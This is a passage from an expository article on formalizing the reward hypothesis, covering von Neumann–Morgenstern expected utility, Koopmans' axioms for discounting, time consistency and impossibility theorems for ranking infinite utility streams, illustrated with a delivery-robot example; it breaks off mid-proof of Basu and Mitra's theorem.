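# Axiomatic formalizations of the reward hypothesis

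## The question and the theorem it starts from (1944)

The reward hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a single numerical signal, the reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of such a signal over time. His statement is informal, and researchers have read it in more than one way. Since 2019 several groups have tried to turn it into theorems. They represent a goal as a ranking of possible futures and look for the conditions under which some reward function reproduces that ranking.

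Their answers build on a theorem from economics in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem concerns choice under risk in general, not rewards or learning machines. It identifies which rankings of risky prospects are equivalent to ranking them by the average of one number, called utility.

### Histories, policies and lotteries

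An agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a delivery robot. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, which together form a transition t. "The robot is in the hall and goes to its charger" is a transition. Suppose the robot has only two transitions, c (charge) and d (deliver). A history h is a finite sequence of transitions, so cd is the history in which the robot charges and then delivers. The empty history ε has no transitions, and t·h is t followed by h. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, include the state that follows the action in each transition and call a history a trajectory.

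A policy is a rule for choosing actions. "Deliver while the battery reads above 20 per cent, otherwise charge" is a policy that depends only on the current battery reading. "Charge after every second delivery" is also a policy, but the robot needs a memory to follow it.

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If a delivery on a full battery leaves the battery low with probability 0.3, that probability is the same whether the robot has just finished charging or has stood idle all morning.

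The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, so rewards of 3, 0 and 5 give a return of 8. Under constant discounting, each reward's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the previous reward's weight, and the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the same rewards give 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 7.05.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are histories, such as a half chance of dd and a half chance of cc. A policy rarely determines which history will occur, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries. The probability of a history is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the environment produces that step's observation given everything so far and the probability that the policy then picks that step's action. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each of two steps to decide between charging and delivering, its policy gives a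 lottery with probability 1/4 on each of cc, cd, dc and dd.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define the goal independently of the environment, as a ranking of all lotteries over finite histories, including histories that a particular environment would never produce. The environment only limits which of these lotteries the agent can bring about.

A ranking of the histories alone would not be enough. Someone who ranks dd above cd and cd above cc could still prefer either cd for certain or an even chance of dd or cc, because the ranking doesn't show how much better one history is than the next. Preferences over lotteries supply that information.

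### The four axioms

Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for whoever holds the goal, say the robot's designer; A ≻ B means that A is better, and A ~ B that the two are equally good. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, the axioms are these:

- *Completeness*: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
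- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: for all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a p from 0 to 1 with pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Completeness means that, given any two alternatives, the designer either prefers one or judges them equal, which is different from having no view. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not sure that people meet this condition. They thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person sometimes can neither pick the better of two alternatives nor call them equal, and they regarded this as a question of fact. They kept the axiom partly because indifference curves, the rival method economists used at the time, also needed it. They remarked that a mathematical theory is still possible without the axiom, but that utility then has many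 dimensions, like a vector.

Transitivity rules out cycles. If the designer ranked dd above dc, dc above cd, and cd above dd, no assignment of numbers to the three could match that ranking.

Independence says that adding the same risk to two options should not change which one is preferred. Suppose a fire drill may keep the robot at its charger for both steps, making the history cc under any plan. If the designer prefers dc to cd when there is no drill, she must also prefer the plan dc to the plan cd when the drill has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. On one side of the coin both options lead to the same thing, so the choice makes no difference, and on the other the choice is between A and B. Either way, the person does at least as well by choosing what she would have chosen without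 the coin. (The axiom excludes p = 0 because both mixtures are then just C, and we learn nothing about A and B by comparing them.) The argument is persuasive as long as the outcomes include everything the designer cares about, and most of the later objections to the axiom come from goals for which they do not.

Continuity means that an outcome, however good or bad, cannot reverse a strict preference if its probability is small enough. If the robot's histories also include one in which it knocks a visitor down the stairs, and the designer considers that far worse than cc, the axiom implies that she would accept some nonzero probability of the accident, perhaps one in a billion, to get dd instead of cd. If she would refuse the risk at every nonzero probability, the theorem does not apply to her goal.

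The notation also treats a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. For example, a one-half chance of a fair coin toss between dd and cc, with cc otherwise, is the same as a one-quarter chance of dd and a three-quarters chance of cc. Someone who enjoys the second toss would not regard these two lotteries as the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed this assumption as an axiom and suspected that it might have "a deeper significance", because of all their postulates it comes closest to ruling out a taste for gambling itself.

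Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among the axioms in their 1944 book. They grouped the axioms under three headings: the ordering, how the ordering relates to the mixing of prospects (if v is better than u, then any chance of v in place of u is an improvement), and the algebra of mixing. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that even the book's third edition of 1953 does not mention independence explicitly, and that this omission caused great confusion. Jacob Marschak and John Nash were the first to publish the condition, both in 1950. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion by observing that the original axioms already contain independence. Those axioms rank abstract "utilities", each of which stands for a whole class of equally good events, so swapping one event for an equally good one inside a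 mixture changes nothing. The modern axioms rank the lotteries themselves, so they have to state this explicitly.

### The theorem and its construction

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem runs as follows. A preference relation on lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(p₁h₁ + … + pₙhₙ) = p₁u(h₁) + … + pₙu(hₙ).

The first line makes u a utility function, and the second makes the utility of a lottery the expected utility of its outcomes. The 1944 edition discussed the axioms and their meaning but omitted the proof, which appeared in an appendix to the second edition.

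The proof builds the function out of break-even points. Take finitely many histories, and let b be the best of them and w the worst, with b ≻ w. (If all are equally good, a constant function will do.) By continuity there is for every history h a probability p(h) at which

h ~ p(h) b + (1 − p(h)) w.

This probability is the break-even point of h. It is unique because a larger chance of b is always strictly better. To see why, let X be the lottery that gives b with probability p > 0 and w otherwise. Since b ≻ w, independence gives X ≻ w. Now take a smaller probability q of b. If q = 0, the lottery is just w, which is worse than X. If q > 0, the lottery is a mixture of X and w with weight q/p on X. Replacing w with X in this mixture gives X itself, so X is strictly better by independence.

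Independence also allows a substitution. If h ~ k, then applying the axiom in both directions shows that putting k in place of h inside any lottery leaves the lottery equally good. So take a lottery with chances q₁, …, qₙ of the histories h₁, …, hₙ and replace each history with its break-even gamble between b and w. What remains has only two prizes, and the total chance of b is

q₁p(h₁) + … + qₙp(hₙ).

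Since a larger chance of b is better, the preferred lottery is the one with the larger total. Each total is the expected value of p, so the break-even points are a utility function.

If there is no best or worst outcome, as can happen when histories may have any finite length, the construction can instead use any two histories b ≻ w as reference points, with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. For a history h better than b, there is a probability p such that getting h with probability p and w otherwise is as good as getting b for certain. Then 1 = p u(h), so u(h) = 1/p. The utility of a history h worse than w is found the same way, from the gamble between b and h that is as good as w for certain.

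The other direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Expected utilities are real numbers, so any two are comparable and their order is transitive. Independence holds because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive p and then adding (1−p)u(C) to both sides cannot reverse it. Continuity holds with p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) whenever u(A) and u(C) differ. In reinforcement learning, a return assigns a number to each history, and a learner compares policies by their expected returns. Any ranking of lotteries by expected return therefore satisfies all four axioms, however complicated the reward function, so no reward function can represent a goal that violates one of them.

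### Utilities for the delivery robot

Let the designer consider the seven histories of at most two steps, and suppose that dd is the best of them and cc the worst. To place dc, she compares dc for certain with a gamble that yields dd with probability p and cc otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the gamble and at p = 0.5 she takes dc. Halving the interval again and again leads to the point at which she finds the two equally good, here 0.6875. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of search, with a tolerance at which it stops, in an algorithm that computes rewards from preferences. Nobody answers such questions to four decimal places, of course, and the axioms idealize in that respect. Her answers for all seven histories are:

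| History | Break-even probability of dd (against cc) | Utility u |
|---|---|---|
| dd | 1 | 12 |
| d | 0.75 | 8 |
| dc | 0.6875 | 7 |
| cd | 0.625 | 6 |
| ε | 0.25 | 0 |
| c | 0.125 | −2 |
| cc | 0 | −4 |

The last column is the middle one on a more convenient scale, u(h) = 16p(h) − 4, which puts the empty history at 0 and the worst and best histories 16 units apart. For d, u = 16 × 0.75 − 4 = 8.

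The table makes it easy to compare any two lotteries. An even chance of dd or c has utility (12 − 2)/2 = 5, and cd for certain has utility 6, so the designer prefers cd. The break-even column gives the same ranking, with 0.5625 for the even chance and 0.625 for cd. The robot that tosses a fair coin at each step gets (−4 + 6 + 7 + 12)/4 = 5.25, which is less than the 7 for a robot that always delivers first and then charges. A robot that delivers first and then tosses its coin gets (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5.

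The choice of 0 and 16 was free, and the theorem leaves exactly this much freedom. Suppose that u and v both represent the same preferences by their expected values. Each history h is as good as a gamble with some chance p of b, and p is the same for both functions because it belongs to the preferences. So

u(h) = u(w) + p (u(b) − u(w)) and v(h) = v(w) + p (v(b) − v(w)).

Solving the second equation for p and putting the result into the first gives u(h) = α + βv(h), where β = (u(b) − u(w)) / (v(b) − v(w)) is positive and α = u(w) − βv(w). Any two utility functions for the same preferences therefore differ only by a shift and a positive change of scale. The break-even column becomes the utility column with β = 16 and α = −4.

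Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with measurement in physics. Mechanics fixes neither a zero nor a unit of energy. Temperature was at first only a ranking from colder to warmer, so any numbers in the right order would have served. The gas thermometer left only the zero and the unit to choose, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero too. They argued that economists had only ranked utilities, and that mixing prospects with probabilities likewise left only a zero and a unit to choose. Vilfredo Pareto had already seen that utility could be measured numerically if people could judge whether two differences in utility were equal, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such judgements. Their own example uses only a choice by a person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. If she would rather have coffee than an even chance of tea or milk,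 then her preference for coffee over milk is larger than her preference for tea over coffee.

For the robot, comparisons of differences in utility hold on every scale. The step from d to dd (4 units), for example, is always half as large as the step from ε to d (8 units). Ratios of utilities depend on the scale. The ratio of dd to cd is 2 when their utilities are 12 and 6, but 1.6 on the break-even scale, so it doesn't show that dd is "twice as good" as cd. Once the empty history has the value 0, only the unit remains free, and ratios of utilities then have a meaning, but only as comparisons with doing nothing.

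Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether they had shown too much, since economists had long questioned the use of mathematical expectation and here it followed from axioms that look harmless. They replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". That is a fair reply, and it means that the 12 beside dd in the table summarizes the designer's choices between gambles. It does not measure satisfaction, or what two deliveries are worth to the people in the building. The theorem guarantees only that a consistent summary of those choices exists.

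### One number for each whole history

The theorem treats outcomes as labels. Its proof never uses the fact that dc and dd begin with the same step, so it would work just as well if dd, dc and cd were three unrelated things. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that each trajectory becomes an entirely independent entity. The designer therefore needs a separate number for every history. With two transitions, there are seven histories up to length two and 2,097,151 up to length twenty.

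Any list of utilities also satisfies the four axioms. If the utility of dc rises from 7 to 14 and the rest of the table stays the same, the axioms still hold, but the designer now wants a charge after a delivery (14 against 12) and a delivery after a charge (6 against −4). In general, an agent with such preferences has to remember its whole past to choose well, even in an MDP, where the present state is enough to predict what comes next.

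The four axioms do yield rewards in a weak sense. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the change it makes to utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). With u(ε) = 0, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so every ranking that satisfies the axioms has a reward of this kind. For dc the changes are 8 and −1, which add up to 7. But the reward for the same transition varies with what came before it. The reward for a delivery is 8 as the first step or after a charge, but 4 after another delivery. The reward for a charge is −2 as the first step or after another charge, but −1 after a delivery. To compute such a reward, the agent or its supervisor may need a complete record of the past, whereas the reward signal in reinforcement learning is supposed to depend on the latest step.

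The four axioms do not determine whether one fixed number for c and one for d, together with some discounting, could reproduce the whole column of utilities, since they hold for both the original table and the altered one. Answering that requires a further condition on preferences, linking the ranking of a history to the ranking of what remains of it after the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately avoided that subject. They proposed placing all events at one standard moment, preferably in the immediate future, and noted that preferences between different periods had "as yet extremely obscure" connections with the theory of saving and interest.

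## Koopmans and the case for a discounted sum (1960–1972)

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to preferences over time. Economists already valued streams of consumption by the discounted sum of utilities that Paul Samuelson had written down in 1937, but the discount was an assumption about people's tastes. As Fonseca explains in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, Koopmans began with a planner's preferences over whole streams and looked for conditions that would imply the formula, including the discount.

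Koopmans ranked infinite streams x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where x₁ is what a person or a society consumes in the first period, x₂ in the second, and so on. By analogy with t·h, a·x denotes the stream that starts with a and continues with x one period late. Since there are no lotteries to average over, a utility function U only has to put the streams in the right order, and any increasing transformation of it, such as U³, would work equally well.

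### Five postulates

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took the existence of U for granted and placed five conditions on it. In terms of preferences they are:

- *Continuity*: streams that are close to each other in every period have nearly the same utility.
- *Sensitivity*: for some a, b and x, the streams a·x and b·x are not equally good.
- *Separability*: the ranking of a·x against b·x is the same for every x, and the ranking of a·x against a·y is the same for every a.
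- *Stationarity*: a·x ≽ a·y if and only if x ≽ y.
- *Extremes*: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Whether a preference is continuous depends on how closeness between streams is measured, and infinite streams allow several measures. Koopmans used the largest gap between two streams in any single period. By that measure, adding one unit a year to a stream from some year onwards moves it one unit away from the original, however distant that year is. If streams instead counted as close whenever they nearly agreed over a long enough opening stretch, continuity alone would make the remote future almost irrelevant. In *Recursive Utility*, Becker and Boyd (2002) credit Koopmans with first noticing that continuity can contain a hidden assumption about short-sightedness.

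Sensitivity requires only that some change in the first period matter when everything afterwards stays the same. This excludes rankings by long-run average consumption, because a change in one period does not change the average of an infinite stream. Fonseca sees an ethical purpose in the postulate, which is to stop a planner from starving the first generation to give all later ones a small permanent gain, but a planner can satisfy it and still make that trade.

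Separability rules out preferences in one period that depend on what happens in the next. For example, someone violates it if she wants fish tonight when she is having meat tomorrow, and meat tonight when she is having fish tomorrow.

Stationarity is the most disputed condition. It implies that a planner who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days, because the second choice is the first with thirty identical days added in front. Both choices are made now, so the postulate doesn't restrict what the planner will want when day 30 arrives. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) note in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that Koopmans needed to impose stationarity only for a single first-period consumption a, since separability then extends it to all the others.

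### The recursive form

These postulates already give U a definite structure. Becker and Boyd prove this in two steps. They fix any reference stream z and define the utility of a single period's consumption as u(a) = U(a·z).

Suppose that u(a) = u(b). Then a·z ~ b·z, and by separability a·x ~ b·x for every x. So the utility of a·x depends on a only through the number u(a). Now suppose that U(x) = U(y). By stationarity a·x ~ a·y for every a, so the utility of a·x depends on x only through the number U(x). Putting the two together,

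U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

for some function V that increases in both arguments. Economists call V the aggregator and utilities of this form recursive. A planner who knows how good the best continuation is can forget its details when she chooses today's consumption, and reinforcement learning relies on the same property when it computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow.

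V need not be a sum. Suppose, for example, that a person rates each period's consumption by a number q between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and gives a stream the utility −(q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃ + …). Becker and Boyd discuss a utility of this kind derived from a model of uncertain lifetimes. Its recursion is U(a·x) = q(a)(U(x) − 1), so the weight on the future is q(a), which is smaller when the first period is better.

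Even such a changeable weight has a limit. Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, define a discount factor α(a) for any recursive utility as the rate at which V rises with future utility, measured on the constant stream (a, a, a, …). Let G(a) be the utility of that stream. It consists of a followed by itself, so G(a) = V(a, G(a)), with consumption itself as the first argument. Differentiating both sides gives

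G′(a) = ∂V/∂a + α(a) G′(a), or (1 − α(a)) G′(a) = ∂V/∂a.

If more consumption is always better, then G′(a) and ∂V/∂a are both positive, and the discount α(a) must be less than 1 at every level of consumption. It may still vary with the level.

### The condition that makes it a sum

To get Samuelson's formula, Koopmans added one more postulate, which his 1972 treatment spells out. Becker and Boyd call it extended independence: for all a, b, c, d, x and y,

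a·b·x ≽ c·d·x if and only if a·b·y ≽ c·d·y.

In words, trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes after tomorrow. The lifetime example has all of the recursive structure but violates this condition. One opening has q = 0.5 in both periods, and another has q = 0.4 today and 0.8 tomorrow. If q is 0.2 in every later period, their utilities are −0.8125 and −0.80, so the second opening is better. If q is 0.8 in every later period, their utilities are −1.75 and −2.00, so the first is better.

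In the derivation by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the extra postulate means that one can rank consumption in periods 1 and 2 without looking at the other periods. By stationarity, the same holds for periods 2 and 3, periods 3 and 4, and so on. Because these groups overlap, William Gorman's 1968 theorem extends the property to every group of periods. The ranking then has an additive form, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, where each f is 0 at some chosen reference consumption.

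Next, put the same consumption in front of every stream. Each x moves back one place, so the sum becomes f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂) + …, and by stationarity it must rank streams exactly as before. Two additive formulas that rank alike can differ only by a shift and a common positive scale. Call the scale β. Then f₂ = βf₁, f₃ = βf₂, and so on, and with u = f₁,

U(x) = u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + … = u(x₁) + βU(x₂, x₃, …).

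So far β could be any positive number. To pin it down, consider consuming a for ever, and let R(a) be the value of that stream. Since it is a followed by itself,

R(a) = u(a) + βR(a).

If β = 1, then u(a) = 0 for every a, so the first period never matters, which contradicts sensitivity. If β > 1, then R(a) = u(a)/(1 − β), which gets smaller as u(a) gets larger. Take β = 2, with u = 1 for a day of cake and u = 0 for a day of bread. Ten days of cake followed by bread forever are worth 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1023, and bread forever is worth 0, but cake forever is worth −1. Bleichrodt and colleagues use this example of someone who prefers cake for any finite number of days but prefers bread forever to cake forever. They exclude this case, leaving only β < 1, with a condition they call tail robustness: if a stream x is strictly better (or worse) than some constant stream, it remains better (or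 worse) when the constant stream replaces everything in x after a sufficiently late date.

The preferences determine β uniquely. They determine u up to a choice of zero and unit, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but through trade-offs between dates rather than gambles. The two utility scales need not agree, which causes problems once there is risk.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also found, as Koopmans had not foreseen, that his conditions force u to be bounded even without the postulate of a best and a worst stream. Suppose that u has no upper limit and that the ranking includes every conceivable stream. Some streams then have an infinite discounted sum and must rank above every stream with a finite sum. This splits the values of U into a lower part with no largest value, because one can always improve the first period a little, and an upper part with no smallest value, because one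 can always make some period a little worse. But Koopmans assumed that the values of U fill an interval, which cannot be split in this way. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of the theorem by leaving the streams with infinite sums out of the ranking, using conditions on preferences alone.

Becker and Boyd report several objections to the sum. John Hicks argued that the amount a person would give up now for more in some later period should depend on her plans for the periods around it, which extended independence forbids. A constant β also gives odd results in economic models. A consumer who faces a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless the rate exactly matches her impatience. In an economy of households with different discount factors, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey thought the only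 reason to study the additive case was that it is easy to work with. The argument for the sum therefore depends on whether we can ignore the links between periods that Hicks described, and that is doubtful even for a robot whose second delivery is worth less than its first.

### Impatience as a result

Koopmans had set out to examine an idea of Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's, that people prefer to have their satisfactions sooner. He made it precise as a property of streams. Take a stream whose first period is better than its second, u(x₁) > u(x₂), and swap the two. The person is impatient, for that stream, if the swap makes it worse. Under the discounted sum the loss is

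u(x₁) + βu(x₂) − u(x₂) − βu(x₁) = (1 − β)(u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

which is positive because β < 1. No postulate mentions a preference for early satisfaction, so impatience here is a theorem. For the recursive form without extended independence the claim is more modest: Koopmans showed impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs", a program being a stream.

In 1964, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson introduced time perspective, a property under which the difference in utility between two streams shrinks when both move further into the future. Fonseca illustrates it with the streams (3, 3, 3, …) and (2, 3, 3, …), which differ by one unit in the first period. Putting the same first period c in front of both gives (c, 3, 3, 3, …) and (c, 2, 3, 3, …), which differ by one unit in the second period. Since the new streams share their first period, they should differ less in utility,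 so a unit in the second period is worth less than a unit in the first. This argument falls short of a proof, because U only ranks streams and differences in U depend on the scale. On the discounted scale, however, the property holds exactly, and each shared period in front multiplies the difference by β.

The result depends on the endless horizon. Over ten periods, a planner could weight each period twice as heavily as the one before without contradiction. The argument against β ≥ 1 worked only because removing the first period of a constant endless stream leaves the same stream. Impatience in Koopmans' theorem thus follows from requiring a continuous utility over all endless streams to which single periods still contribute, and later work asked whether a ranking could avoid impatience. Discounting does not protect early generations absolutely. With β = 0.99, one extra unit of utility in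 every period from the second onwards is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 units in the first period, so a planner would accept any smaller first-period loss to get it.

### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

In 1955, Robert Strotz raised the problem of a planner whose preferences lead her to abandon her plan later. Becker and Boyd write that the problem does not arise under stationary, separable preferences. That is true only if the planner keeps using the same ranking in later periods, which Koopmans' postulates do not guarantee because they describe a single ranking at a single date.

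Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated the properties involved by allowing a person a different ranking of dated payments at each date. Three amounts are enough to explain them:

| Amount | When she decides | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | today | the least she would accept next week in place of $100 today |
| B | today | the least she would accept in five weeks in place of $100 in four weeks |
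| C | in four weeks | the least she would accept a week later in place of $100 on that day |

Her preferences are stationary if A = B, so that delaying both options equally makes no difference. They are time invariant if A = C, so that she treats the same kind of choice the same way whatever the date. They are time consistent (called dynamic consistency in later sections) if B = C, so that in four weeks she still wants what she planned today. Any two of these equations imply the third, and Halevy proves the general statement by the same substitution.

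Halevy also measured the three amounts, with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia and a delayed payment that ranged from $99 to $110. The main experiment had 117 students and a follow-up had 59. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their preferences must have changed between the two dates. Halevy suggests that they had not foreseen how much they would need the cash. The sums were small, but the results held under different stakes and payment schemes, and they are hard to reconcile with treating time inconsistency and present bias as one phenomenon.

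Hyperbolic discounting, which economists introduced because people's choices violate stationarity, shows what happens when time invariance holds and stationarity does not. Suppose a person gives a payment d days away the weight 1/(1 + 0.2d). Today, she prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow, since 110/1.2 = 91.7. But she prefers 110 in 101 days to 100 in 100 days, since 110/21.2 = 5.19 and 100/21 = 4.76, so she plans to wait for the 110. Under time invariance, she applies the same weights to the same delays later, and she still plans to wait until the 100 is five days away, when the two options are equal (100/2 = 110/2.2 = 50). After that she prefers the 100, and on day 100 she takes it, contrary to her original plan.

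Among weights that depend only on the delay, only constant discounting ensures that a person never reverses a choice between neighbouring days. Avoiding reversals requires the ratio between the weights of day d and day d + 1 to be the same for every d, and weights with a constant ratio β are β, β², β³ and so on.

The restriction to delays is essential, however. Suppose an agent attaches the weights 1/(1 + 0.2t) to dates, with t counted from the day it was switched on, and keeps them. On day 0 it still takes 100 over 110 a day later. On day 100 it compares 100/21 with 110/21.2, the same comparison it made on day 0 when planning for that date, and waits for the 110 as planned. The agent grows more patient with age, since the weight of the next day relative to the present one rises from 0.83 on day 0 to 0.99 on day 100. But it never changes a plan, so its preferences are consistent without being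 stationary or time invariant. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter analyzed this case for reinforcement learning in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), where an agent may have a different discount function at every age. The agent is consistent exactly when its function at each age is the original function for the remaining dates multiplied by a positive constant, which cancels from every comparison.

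So one can give up stationarity and keep consistency, which is the more plausible requirement of rationality. Wolfgang Schwarz goes further in *Time consistency and stationarity* (2017), writing that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. His example is a preference about having wine on one particular day. The preference is not stationary, yet a person and her future self agree on it. A designer who wants the robot at the front door on the morning of an inspection has the same sort of preference. Koopmans' theorem applies to her preference only if the description of each period records whether it is the day of the inspection.

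### Certain streams and an agent that faces chance

Koopmans' theorem concerns streams that are certain, and an agent in a Markov decision process seldom gets to choose one. The designer's utilities for the delivery robot show how much this leaves open. Beside them are the discounted sums for a reward of 8 for a delivery, a reward of −2 for a charge, and β = ½:

| History | Designer's utility | Discounted sum |
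|---|---|---|
| dd | 12 | 12 |
| d | 8 | 8 |
| dc | 7 | 7 |
| cd | 6 | 2 |
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| c | −2 | −2 |
| cc | −4 | −3 |

Both columns put the seven histories in the same order, so an observer who never saw her choose between gambles could conclude that she discounts by half at each step. But she prefers cd to an even chance of dd or c (her utilities are 6 and 5), while the discounted sum ranks the gamble higher (2 and 5). No other constant discount matches her utilities. The single-step histories fix the rewards at 8 for d and −2 for c, and then dd requires 8 + 8β = 12, or β = ½, while cd requires −2 + 8β = 6, or β = 1. The same problem arises for endless streams, since U and U³ order them identically but can rank gambles between them differently.

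One could combine the two theories by ranking lotteries over streams. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, finds such a ranking hard to interpret for an agent that acts, because the uncertainty in a finished stream has been resolved. If the robot risked the stairs and didn't fall, the stream doesn't show how it would have behaved at the bottom, and it is unclear whether a ranking should count the risk or only the outcome. The agent also never chooses between arbitrary lotteries over streams. These objections apply to von Neumann–Morgenstern rankings of histories as much as to Koopmans, and they are weaker if one takes the ranking to describe the designer's goal rather than the agent's choices.

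Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans' postulates to a setting with chance and obtained stronger results than Koopmans on the form of the utility function and on impatience. According to Pitis, Epstein's conclusion that the discount never exceeds 1 depends on assuming that utility is bounded over arbitrary streams of outcomes.

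## Can endless futures be ranked without favouring the near? (1965–2010)

Koopmans' postulates force his planner to be impatient, but many philosophers and economists think she should not be. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of his happiness "from a universal point of view". In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. Between 1965 and 2010, economists worked out how much of everything else a planner can keep if she ranks endless futures without discounting.

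### Anonymity and Pareto

Take streams of utilities, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), with every entry between 0 and 1. The entry xₜ can stand for the well-being of generation t, or for how well the delivery robot does on day t. Two conditions express what the planner wants:

- *Anonymity*: if y is x with the entries at two dates swapped, then x ~ y.
- *Pareto*: if x is at least as high as y at every date and higher at one or more dates, then x ≻ y.

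With finitely many dates, the plain sum satisfies both conditions. The streams (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each add up to 2, and raising any entry raises the total. With infinitely many dates, the plain sum no longer works because most totals are infinite.

Anonymity covers any finite number of swaps. Extending it to all reorderings of infinitely many entries would contradict Pareto. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so an infinite reordering turns one into the other, and the extended axiom would rank them equal. But Pareto ranks the first higher, because it is higher at date 1 and equal everywhere else. Anyone who accepts Pareto therefore has to restrict anonymity, usually to finite reorderings.

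### Diamond's theorem (1965)

Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) examined how much impatience several sets of axioms imply under two definitions of closeness between streams. The first, Koopmans' measure, is the largest gap between two streams at any single date. Under the second, the product topology, a sequence of streams approaches a limit if it does so at each date separately, even if it takes longer and longer to do so at remote dates. A ranking is continuous if x ≽ y whenever a sequence of streams approaches x and each of them is at least as good as y, and similarly with "at most as good". Diamond proved that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies anonymity, Pareto and continuity under the largest-gap measure.

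The proof is short for the product topology. Let eₙ be the stream with a 1 at date n and 0 elsewhere. Anonymity implies that all these streams are equally good. The entry at any fixed date is 0 once n exceeds that date, so the sequence e₁, e₂, … converges to the stream of 0s. Since every eₙ is at least as good as e₁, continuity implies that the stream of 0s is too. This contradicts Pareto, which ranks e₁ strictly higher.

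The argument fails under the largest-gap measure, because every eₙ stays at distance 1 from the stream of 0s. A different proof compares any stream x with the constant streams (c, c, c, …) for c from 0 to 1. The values of c at which the constant stream is at least as good as x form a closed set that contains 1, and those at which it is at most as good form a closed set that contains 0. Together these sets cover the interval from 0 to 1, so they share a point, and by Pareto they share only one. Call it W(x). This number ranks streams exactly as the preference does, so a continuous ranking that satisfies Pareto always comes from a real-valued function. The proof then needs only the fact that no such function, continuous or not, can also be anonymous.

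Koopmans had already noticed that requiring continuity can implicitly build in neglect of the distant future. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (2026) proves that the product topology is the finest notion of closeness that guarantees such neglect. Shinotsuka's *Equity, continuity, and myopia* uses the Mackey topology, which also gives little weight to differences in the far future, and shows that anonymity and continuity then leave only the ranking that never prefers one future to another, even without Pareto. The largest-gap measure has no such bias, so Diamond's theorem for it is more troubling.

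### Basu and Mitra's theorem (2003)

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and proved in 2003 that no function assigning a real number to each stream satisfies both anonymity and Pareto, even if every entry is 0 or 1. Their proof shows that such a function would need uncountably many non-overlapping intervals on the number line, which can hold only countably many.

Suppose that W is a function of this kind. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of their denominators: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, and so on. For each real number r strictly between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 at date n if the n-th fraction is smaller than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed into a 1. For example,

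x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

y(0.45) = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

By Pareto, W(y(r)) is larger than W(x(r)). So every r has its own interval on the number line, running from W(x(r)) to W(y(r)).

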